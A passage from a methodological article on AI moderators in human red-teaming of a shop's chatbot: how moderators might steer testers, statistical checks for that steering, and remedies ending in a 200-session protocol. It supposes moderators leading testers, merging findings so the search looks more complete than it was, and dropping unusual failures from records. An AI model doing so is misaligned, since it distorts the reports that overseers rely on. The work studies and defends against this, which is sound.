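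Other research mostly agrees that the effects are small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, though results varied a lot. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to create false findings by giving strong cues in opposite directions to the two sides of a comparison. They found no evidence that this could eliminate or reverse any of four well-known effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

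None of these participants was red-teaming, and most of the cues were a sentence or two in written instructions. An AI moderator can repeat a cue throughout a session by praising some findings more than others. A single weak cue might therefore be milder than the moderator's accidental ones, and the true behaviour could then lie outside the two results.

Strong cues are safer for this reason, and the shop could also test them with far fewer sessions. If half of the testers normally try dialect, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 percentage points, and the shop would need roughly 930 sessions in each direction to detect it reliably. It would need about 43 in each direction to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, or 30 percentage points.

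## Signs of steering in ordinary session records

Most teams that use an AI moderator will never run an experiment with hundreds of testers. After an ordinary round of testing, they have only their transcripts and a list of findings. From these, they can measure how the moderator behaved, check whether its questions predict the findings, and estimate how many failures the sessions missed. Any of these checks can give a team reason to suspect steering, but without random assignment, none can prove that the moderator changed what testers found.

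The shop needs the full transcripts and chat logs to look for signs of steering. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI-written summaries may omit or alter details. A summary is also unlikely to mention that the moderator asked a leading question.

### Measuring the moderator's questions

Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, had five AI interviewers repeat three published interview studies, on weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Each interviewer questioned 30 people on each topic, or 450 people in all. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the transcripts. Three of its measures are especially relevant to steering:

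| Measure | What it counts | Agreement with experts | Correlation, simulated and human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | Interviewer's turns that suggest an answer or assume something | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Guide coverage | Share of planned subtopics that the person's answers address | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Novel responses | Relevant answers that fit none of the planned subtopics | None reported | 0.90 |

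Three experts in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts to check the model's scoring. For leading questions, the model agreed with the experts at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed with one another at 0.68, so the model was about as reliable as another expert. The 0.69 for guide coverage instead measures the average overlap between the topics the model identified and those the experts identified.

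If the shop's guide lists refunds, deliveries and privacy, a remark about dialect would count as a novel response. A moderator whose sessions contain many leading questions, cover the whole guide and produce almost no novel responses may be keeping testers to the topics in the guide. But the same scores could mean that the testers had nothing unexpected to report. A leading question may also be harmless if the tester corrects it, and Ivey and colleagues point out that some interviewers ask leading questions on purpose.

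The counts are better for comparing moderators than for judging a single question. Suppose a moderator asks 20 questions per session, one of them leading, and the scoring model flags 80 per cent of leading questions and 5 per cent of the others. Over 100 sessions, it would flag 80 leading questions and 95 neutral ones. A comparison can still be wrong if the model scores one moderator more leniently, for instance because that moderator's text resembles its own.

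The last column of the table covers simulated participants. Ivey and colleagues gave each one a short biography, six traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose, and 200 invented memories. For each question the interviewer asked, a program retrieved the five most relevant memories, and a language model used them to write an answer. The same five interviewers then repeated all three studies with these participants. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the 15 simulated studies and the 15 human ones was 0.86. The shop could therefore try out a moderator on simulated testers to get a fair idea of how many leading questions it will ask.

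This result shows that an interviewer's habits carry over from simulated people to real ones, but it doesn't show that those habits change anyone's findings. All five interviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences between them came from their prompts and software. The simulation may predict less well when moderators run on different models. The researchers also helped the simulation's predictions by matching the simulated participants' traits to the human participants' self-reported traits.

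The simulation left out hostile, uncooperative people. This omission may matter more in red-teaming than in market research, because testers may spend a session playing angry customers and could stay in character when the moderator questions them.

When a question made them uncomfortable, simulated participants tended to say so ("I don't really want to get into it"), and the interviewer moved on. Real people more often kept quiet, then reported the question with an on-screen button or left a note in the survey afterwards. The correlation for comfort was only 0.60, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.85. A tester who dislikes being asked about their own dialect may likewise just give short answers, and the transcript wouldn't show why.

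### Predicting findings from the moderator's words

In a moderator-only test, the shop removes everything the testers said and trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on what remains. The classifier might predict whether a session's record includes the dialect problem. If it predicts well on sessions left out of its training, the moderator's words carry information about the finding.

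Accuracy is a poor measure here. If 6 per cent of sessions report the dialect problem, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 94 per cent of the time. Researchers often use the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so the rare outcome counts as much as the common one. A classifier that always answers "no" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.48 in this example.

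Watawana and colleagues used macro-F1 in their study of depression interviews. These are the scores of one of their two classifiers, a language model called Longformer:

| Interviews | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, average of five splits | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| English, person-controlled interviewer, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| The same, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 |
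| English, automatic interviewer, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| The same, test set | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A second classifier, which relied more on keywords, did slightly better (by 0.03 or 0.04) with the interviewer's words than with the participant's in the Italian interviews and both English development sets. Interviewer-only classifiers therefore usually matched or beat participant-only ones, with one clear exception in the third row.

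The small differences mean little because the researchers chose the best version of each classifier on the development sets, which inflates those scores, and the first English development set has only 35 interviews. The keyword classifier using participants' words scored 0.85 on that set but only 0.59 on the test set from the same collection. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes this collection as small and noisy, and notes that its labels come from a self-report questionnaire, not a diagnosis.

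The Italian difference is much larger, but it may not come entirely from the questions. The transcription software treated the gaps between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech. In an English interview transcribed the same way, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", which is unlikely in a mental health interview. Some of the signal could therefore come from pauses or background noise.

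Even a real signal may only reflect the interviewer's reactions to the answers. *DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the person-controlled interviews, found this. People who said they had been diagnosed with depression got further questions about it, so those questions identified them only after they had disclosed it. A classifier that saw only the interviewer's words had a macro-F1 of 0.60 with the first half of each interview, and 0.84 with either the second half or the whole interview.

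The shop's moderator might ask "What did you write in dialect?" only after a tester mentions dialect. The question would then predict dialect reports very well without having caused any. The shop can reduce this problem by analyzing only what the moderator said, including in the briefing, before the tester first raised the subject. If those words still predict the finding, steering is more plausible but not certain, because the moderator may have responded to an earlier clue, such as the tester writing to it in dialect.

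A low score also doesn't show that the moderator had no influence. Neither the score nor the spread of the severity ratings can reveal an influence that is the same in every session, such as a refund example that keeps nearly everyone from trying dialect.

Some influence also shows up only in the combination of question and answer. Suppose the moderator asks half of the testers "Was the reply fine?" and the other half "Was anything wrong with the reply?" In each group, half of the testers would say yes to either question, and the rest would say no to either. Each question then leads to a recorded failure half of the time, as does each answer, so neither predicts failures by itself. Yet every tester's record would have been the opposite if they had heard the other question.

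*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports a milder version of this in a well-known collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6 per cent. With that noun, the classifier solved about 15 per cent of the examples that had seemed impossible to guess from part of the input.

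### Estimating how many failures the sessions missed

If the shop has two separate lists of findings, it can estimate how many failures are missing from both. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

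Suppose that sessions with the AI moderator found 40 specific failures, such as an invented 14-day limit on refunds. Sessions without a moderator found 30, and 20 failures are on both lists. The unmoderated sessions found 20 of the 40 failures on the moderated list, or half. If they also found half of all the failures in the chatbot, the total is twice 30:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different failures (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves an estimated ten that nobody found. This method doesn't require seeding failures, but the estimate is rough. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives 59.5 failures in total, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 50 to 70, so the shop may have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

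Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s, treating the defects each inspector finds as one list. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a tool that treats each batch of bug reports from a crowd of testers as a list. In its worked example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, and the formula predicted 24 in total. More recently, researchers have applied the method to security audits by language models, according to Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026).

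### Why a shared brief makes the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. A shared brief breaks this assumption. If both groups of testers read the same instructions about refunds and deliveries, both will find many of the same failures and miss many of the same ones. The lists then overlap too much. In this invented example, the chatbot really has 100 failures:

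| Failures | In the chatbot | Found with moderator | Found without | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the brief | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Other subjects | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Within each of the first two rows, the two groups find failures independently, and the last column gives the average overlap. The totals are the same as before, so the shop would again estimate 60 failures and conclude that it had missed about ten, when it had actually missed 50.

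Estimating each type of failure separately corrects this. The formula gives 32 × 24 ÷ 19.2 = 40 for subjects in the brief and 8 × 6 ÷ 0.8 = 60 for the others, a total of 100. Large differences between types are realistic. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested how well AI models find security flaws in code. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference cases of some types, such as SQL injection, and none of others, such as insecure connections. The testing company's own tool defined the reference cases, so a miss might sometimes be a disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

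The correction works least well where the shop needs it most. A real overlap is a whole number, so it can't be 0.8. If one of the "other" failures is on both lists, the estimate for that row is 48. If two are, it falls to 24, and if none are, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies a related method to conditions in which nobody has tested a machine-learning system, describes the same trade-off, in which finer categories capture more of the differences that matter but leave less data in each. Estimates by type also help only if the shop has chosen the right types. If it files the dialect problem under "tone", the easy and hard failures stay mixed together.

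A moderator that steers testers does not necessarily bias the estimate of total failures. If the unmoderated sessions were equally likely to find every failure, they would still show what share of the total the moderated sessions had found. The estimate is too low when the same failures are easy for both groups to find, and too high when each group tends to find what the other misses. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an overestimate that arose when researchers counted citations in mathematical texts by label and by name. Authors need only one of the two to cite a result, so the two lists overlapped little.

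Theodoro's tests show that estimates based on several logs can be badly wrong when the logs lose records for the same reason. The tests compared estimates of how many actions AI agents had taken, based on incomplete logs, with the true number in a separate ledger. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. With only those two, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide. Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, raised the number of runs in which the interval contained the true number to 269. These figures exclude 23 runs with technical problems.

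Two groups of testers with the same brief can miss the same flaws. Complaints from real customers would make a better second list, because customers have never read the brief. The narrow intervals in Theodoro's tests also suggest that the shop can't detect the problem from the estimate itself, so it has to know how the two lists were made.

Somebody also has to decide which reports describe the same failure. If "a bit short with me" and "leaves out the tracking link in dialect" are recorded as two failures when they are the same one, the overlap is undercounted. Missing five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80, while wrongly matching five extra pairs would lower it to 48. A moderator that merges similar findings in its write-ups can therefore make the search look more complete than it was.

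The failures that testers found only in unmoderated sessions are worth reading one by one. If most of them involve dialect, the moderator may be leading testers away from testing dialect. But if testers chose whether to have a moderator, the unmoderated group may simply have included more dialect speakers.

### The chance of finding something new

With only one list, the shop can use Good–Turing estimation, which relies on failure types that have appeared exactly once. If 100 sessions each report one failure, and six types appear only once, the chance that the next report will be of a new type is roughly 6 per cent. *STADS* (2018), which applies such methods to automated software testing, explains that rare discoveries contain almost all the information about what is still undiscovered. A moderator that leaves remarks about unusual failures out of the record removes the data used for this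 estimate.

Li, Hays and colleagues developed a version that lets a team check the result after every session and stop when the risk is low enough (*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, 2026). They tried it on 5,001 recorded sessions with AI coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent. The method gives a rare but disastrous failure no more weight than a trivial one.

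The guarantee applies to future use only if the test sessions resemble that use, or if the team knows exactly how the two differ and can adjust for it. Red-teamers deliberately try unusual things, and nobody knows how much more often they do so than customers. In red-teaming, the figure is therefore closer to the chance that another session of the same kind will find something new. If the moderator keeps sending testers back to refunds, the number of types seen exactly once in 100 sessions might be one instead of six. The estimate would then fall from 6 to 1 per cent, even though the chatbot had not changed.

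## Ways to reduce a moderator's influence

Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on human red-teamers. The evidence for them comes from brainstorming experiments, surveys, witness interviews and language models that grade text. Most of the remedies take little effort, but some conflict with each other, so a team can't adopt them all.

### Exploration before the moderator speaks

The simplest remedy is to keep the moderator silent until the shop's testers have attacked the chatbot alone and written down what they found. This mainly protects t, because the testers do this work before anyone mentions refunds. It also protects r, because the testers' own words are on record before a moderator can rephrase them.

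In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The ideas of people who started with GPT-4 overlapped more with the model's. These people also had somewhat fewer ideas, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.063). The overlap result is unsurprising, since people can't copy ideas they haven't seen yet, but it is still useful to a red team, which wants ideas that testers haven't copied.

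According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), telling people to diversify has little effect once they have settled into a line of thinking. If a moderator opens with an example about refunds, adding "but try other things too" probably won't undo its influence.

A moderator that stays silent for too long can be less useful, though. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to design a product, with 15 minutes to search for ideas and 15 to select and develop the best. Teams that had a language model during the search ended it with about 20 distinct ideas, compared with about four for teams without one. Other teams got the same model only during selection, and experts rated their work 0.62 standard deviations less creative than that of the early group. The late group still submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI. A red team may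 value that breadth more than a designer would, but only if testers still have time to try the ideas. The moderator should therefore join while much of the session remains.

Free exploration also reduces the risk of missing a problem because of a moderator's blind spot. In an earlier example, half of all possible moderators never produced a dialect report, so 200 sessions with one moderator had about a 50 per cent chance of missing the problem. Suppose the unmoderated part gives each session a 2 per cent chance of a dialect report. The chance of missing the problem in all 200 sessions then falls to about 1 per cent (0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰). This works only if somebody reads the testers' own notes as well as the moderator's summary.

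Early notes can preserve mistakes too. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* tested a form that witnesses fill in by themselves. A week later, the witnesses repeated 67 per cent of the correct details from their first account and 55 per cent of the incorrect ones. But 21 per cent of the details in the second account were new and correct, so a debrief is still worth holding after testers have written their notes.

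### The dispute over fixed questions

Survey researchers disagree about how far interviewers should depart from a script. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives the example of a babysitter who works for several families. An interviewer asks whether she had more than one job last week, and she wants to know whether her work counts as one job or several. Under strict standardisation (Fowler and Mangione, 1990), the interviewer uses only neutral probes and leaves her to interpret the question. If all interviewers do this, they have little opportunity to influence answers.

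Schober and Conrad argued in 1997 that identical words can mean different things to different people. As an alternative to asking everyone the same question in the same words, they proposed conversational interviewing, in which the interviewer can explain what a question means, for example that the survey counts babysitting for several families as one job. They tested both methods in a laboratory, using questions about invented situations so that they knew the right answers. Both methods gave almost perfect accuracy in simple cases. In complicated ones, clarification made answers almost 60 per cent more accurate, but the interviews took more than three times as long. Conrad adds in *Conversational Interviewing* that clarification helped whether or not people had asked for it.

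The 2000 study tested both methods with real households. Interviewers questioned 227 people twice, using the strict method the first time and either method the second. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) gives the main results. People changed 22 per cent of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11 per cent when it was strict. Changed answers aren't necessarily better, and Austin and colleagues interpreted similar changes after AI interviews as a sign of instability. But interviewers in the 2000 study also asked people what they had bought, and 95 per cent of "yes" answers about purchases in the conversational interviews fitted the official definitions, compared with 57 per cent in the strict ones.

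In Hubbard and colleagues' experiment with 490 people, clarification helped as much with opinion questions as with factual ones, although the experiment judged quality only by whether people changed their answers. The strict side's main worry, that clarification increases the differences between interviewers, also looks weaker than it once did. *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* reports that clarification improved answers in a national face-to-face survey without substantially increasing those differences.

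In red-teaming, whether a moderator should explain a question depends on whether the question needs a definition. "What did the chatbot do?" doesn't need one, and a moderator that elaborates on it may suggest an answer to the tester. But if a tester who is asked "Did it reveal personal data?" wonders whether an order number counts, the moderator should give the definition, because a wrong guess could cause the shop to miss a finding.

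But clarification worked in the surveys because official definitions existed, and nobody has yet defined a new type of failure. If a moderator tells a tester whether a curt reply to a dialect speaker counts as unfair treatment, it decides the matter for the tester. The moderator should explain the words in its question and let the tester describe the finding.

The conversational interviewers always read the question as written before explaining it. An AI moderator can similarly ask fixed, neutral probes about each finding before adaptive ones. The first answers are then comparable across sessions, and the adaptive questions can't affect them. This approach takes time, and a badly worded fixed probe would mislead every tester in the same way.

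### Where to place probes and how many to ask

*Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* (Barari, Slowinski and colleagues at NORC, 2024) reports a trial in which chatbot probes made answers more specific but led more people to drop out. It recommends putting probes in the middle or towards the end, because too much probing early on may drive people away. It also suggests running a pilot to find questions where probing fails, and randomising both the order of the questions and which answers get a probe. The order matters because the question that gained most from probing in the trial was also the first one everybody answered, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its subject or its position was responsible.

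Randomised probes would let the shop measure how follow-ups affect r in ordinary sessions, but it would lose some reports. Leaving a random quarter of dialect remarks without a follow-up would lower r from 0.8 to 0.7, using the earlier figures (80 per cent reported with a follow-up, 40 per cent without). The loss should be smaller if the shop withholds only the adaptive probes and asks the fixed ones every time.

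A minimum number of follow-ups for each failure type also protects r, since it stops a moderator from asking three questions about refunds and none about privacy. AI moderators would probably comply, though the evidence is indirect and comes from market research, where they covered planned subjects well. But if the moderator classifies "a bit short with me" as a remark about tone, its required questions will be about tone, even if the remark points to a different failure. Setting a minimum for every remark, regardless of category, avoids this problem. Both rules take session time, and testers with nothing to add may pad their answers.

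### What the moderator shouldn't know

The shop can leave the name of the target's developer and the suspected weaknesses out of the moderator's prompt. The moderator is then less likely to hint at what red-teamers should find, as Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly hinted at the answers. This reduces the moderator's influence on r, and also on t if the moderator suggests attacks.

Experiments show that labels can change the scores models give when grading. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models grade sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool. Without labels, the graders didn't favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered its score, regardless of which model had made it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias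 in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false model names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points but ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12. Questions about specific qualities therefore seem safer than asking for an overall verdict.

Other irrelevant details can have similar effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a model rated a business model 12 to 13 points higher when the prompt named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as the backer than when it named an unknown person. In a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a model gave the same document a lower score when the filename named an AI as its author.

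Hiding the target's name from the moderator may not be enough in a debrief, because the moderator sees the target's replies and might recognise their style. Chae and colleagues chose material without a recognisable style. Hiding the name also doesn't remove errors that the moderator and the target share. A moderator without the shop's refund policy can't tell when a rule is invented, so whoever judges the findings later needs the policy.

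### Several moderators instead of one

If the shop randomly assigns moderators from different developers, one model's habits no longer affect every session. Under the earlier variance formula, four unrelated moderators would reduce the standard error of 200 severity ratings from 0.158 to about 0.10.

Using a variety of AI moderators may also keep red-teamers' findings diverse. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) revisits an experiment in which AI help made people's stories more alike. It attributes this to the AI's ideas coming from identical prompts, and proposes varying those ideas. Giving one model several prompts would be cheaper than using several models, but the moderators would have more in common.

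Models from different developers can still neglect the same things. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, AI ideas covered more of the range of human ideas as their number grew to 1,000, but some parts remained hard to reach. If dialect is hard for all four moderators to reach, only the testers' own exploration is likely to find the problem. The shop also has to pilot and maintain four systems, and each will run too few sessions for the shop to compare them precisely.

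### A human who relays the questions

The shop could also put a person between the AI and the tester. The AI would draft questions, and the person would decide which to ask. This is meant to protect r, and also t if the AI drafts attack suggestions. Two studies from 2026 tried something similar in ordinary interviews.

*Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes sessions in which 17 interviewers, most of them fairly inexperienced, each interviewed a researcher playing a role. A second researcher posed as a co-interviewer, pasted the answers into GPT-4o, and chose which of its follow-up questions to ask, sometimes editing them first. The interviewers learned only afterwards that a model had written the questions.

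*Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research* (2026), a fuller account of the study, reports that the interviewers generally found the questions useful, but many disliked the timing. One complained that the co-interviewer had jumped to the main question too soon, after which "there was basically nothing left to talk about". A human had chosen that moment, so human control didn't prevent the problem. But the researchers were varying the timing on purpose, so this is a poor test of what a careful person would do. Some interviewers preferred questions in the middle of the interview or later, much as NORC advises. Most also wanted a human to have the final say, but the study recorded opinions, not how many bad questions the co-interviewer stopped.

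The second study, from September, tested a tool called ProbeAssist. Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026), in *The Interviewer's Perspective*, had 18 interviewers conduct three short interviews each. In one they had no AI, in another they could request keywords, and in the third full questions appeared automatically. These are the averages per interview:

| Help from AI | Interviewer's own follow-ups | AI-assisted follow-ups | Length in minutes |
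|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | – | 10.1 |
| Keywords on request | 6.44 | 3.39 | 13.8 |
| Full questions, automatically | 5.72 | 3.00 | 12.7 |

The AI seems to have added about three questions without replacing the interviewers' own. But the interview without AI always came first, and the same person played the interviewee each time, so some of the increase could come from practice or familiarity.

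The interviewers felt firmly in control, with average ratings of about 6.2 out of 7, but their comments are less reassuring. They could dismiss poor suggestions at once, but had to weigh good ones against their own plans while the interviewee waited. One described "creative shadowing", in which the AI's idea displaced her own. Another said the convenience of ready-made questions was an incentive to use them. A leading question about refunds can be fluent and relevant, so people might well accept it.

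Neither study shows that the human effectively checks the AI's suggestions. The shop could test this by mixing deliberately leading questions into the suggestions, just as it might seed failures in the chatbot, and counting how many the person rejects or rewrites. Suggesting keywords might work better than suggesting full questions because the person has to word the questions, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this leads to fewer leading questions. This arrangement also needs a trained person in every session, who could probably run the debrief from a written guide without the AI.

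### Separate judges and corrections by testers

A separate judge, either a person or another model, can read the chat log and decide whether a finding counts and how serious it is. A moderator is a poor choice for this if it has already spent ten minutes treating the relevant remark as a complaint about tone. Using a separate judge protects r, provided that the judge doesn't work only from the moderator's summary.

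*Same question, different history* (2026) examines whom language models credit when there are rival claimants. Two AI annotators coded the answers, and neither coded answers from its own model. They agreed on 98.4 per cent of 190,607 decisions about which claimants an answer named, and 97 per cent of the time on whether an answer erased a claimant or gave any acknowledgement. But erasure was rare, and their chance-corrected agreement on it was only 0.60. Many failures found in red-teaming are also rare, so a red-teaming organisation should examine the cases on which its judges disagree.

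Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a panel of ten language models gave consistent ratings but missed a drawback of late AI access that human experts detected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) checked two measurements made with language models against hand coding, and only one passed. A person should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some from sessions where it found nothing.

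Testers know what they meant, so they can correct the record in only a few minutes. But asking them "Is this right?" is a weak safeguard, since respondents in the NORC survey confirmed nearly every label the chatbot proposed. It is probably better to show testers their own early notes next to the moderator's version and ask what is missing. Maier and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of ideas a model had rewritten, so testers might also be less inclined to correct a rewritten report. The shop should keep both versions, in case a tester deletes a real finding after deciding the curt reply was their own fault.

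### What to disclose

Outsiders can't assess a moderator's influence unless the shop reports how it used the moderator:

- **Model and version.** A product name isn't precise enough. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, for instance, specifies a dated version for every call to a model.
- **Prompts and interview guide.** Readers need the exact wording, including any list of suspected failures.
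- **Full transcripts.** These should cover the briefing, the suggestions and the debrief, together with the chat logs. If a human relayed questions, the record should also show what the AI proposed and what the human changed.
- **Deviations.** Examples are refusals, a switch to another model, skipped questions and changes to the prompt partway through.

Disclosing transcripts gives other people a chance to notice a moderator's steering, though it doesn't reduce steering during the session. Transcripts may contain customers' addresses or working attacks, so the shop can remove these from the public version and give an independent auditor the complete one.

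### A protocol for 200 sessions

Suppose the shop has 200 testers for an hour each. It randomly assigns 100 to use a written guide and 100 to work with AI moderators, with 25 testers for each of four models from different developers. It divides the dialect speakers evenly between the groups, and everyone types on a computer.

| Minutes | What happens | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Everyone reads the same short brief, with no examples or list of failures | t |
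| 5–25 | Testers attack the chatbot alone | t |
| 25–30 | Testers write down their findings and untried ideas, and the software locks these notes | r |
| 30–45 | The moderator or guide helps with the testers' ideas, then suggests a subject they haven't tried | t and s |
| 45–55 | The software asks two fixed probes about each finding. The moderator or guide then asks further questions about a random three-quarters of the findings, and the software finally asks once about each failure type on the shop's list | r |
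| 55–60 | Testers compare the new record with their notes and correct it | r |

Afterwards, another model judges the findings. It comes from a different developer than the moderator and the target. It gets the chat log, both versions of the record and the refund policy, but no information about which moderator the tester had. A person checks disputed cases and a random sample of the rest.

The first conflict is over time. Free exploration takes up 20 of the 35 minutes available for attacks, so testers have less time to use the moderator's ideas. The ten-minute debrief has room for 15 questions if each question and answer takes 40 seconds. For a tester with four findings, eight of those questions are fixed probes and three cover a list of refunds, deliveries and privacy, which leaves four for the moderator's own questions.

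The required questions about each failure type would also reveal the shop's expectations to the moderator, so the software asks them itself after the moderator has finished. The moderator can explain the terms in the fixed questions, but it can't say whether a particular rule is real because the refund policy is hidden from it.

Using four AI moderators makes the results less dependent on one model but leaves little data on each. Suppose the shop has planted the dialect problem, and testers find it after minute 30 in 60 per cent of sessions with the written guide and 40 per cent of sessions with AI moderators. With 100 sessions in each group, the chance of detecting this difference is roughly 80 per cent, or somewhat less if the four models differ. If two of the AI moderators differed by the same amount, the chance of detecting it with 25 sessions each would be about 29 per cent.

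The protocol leaves out human relays because they would require a trained person in each AI-moderated session and would add their own differences. The shop uses its staff to check the judge's decisions instead. If it had to shorten the sessions, it could drop the adaptive questions first, since the fixed probes and the testers' notes would still record each finding. Cutting the free exploration would do more damage, because later questions can't reveal what testers would have tried before hearing any suggestions.
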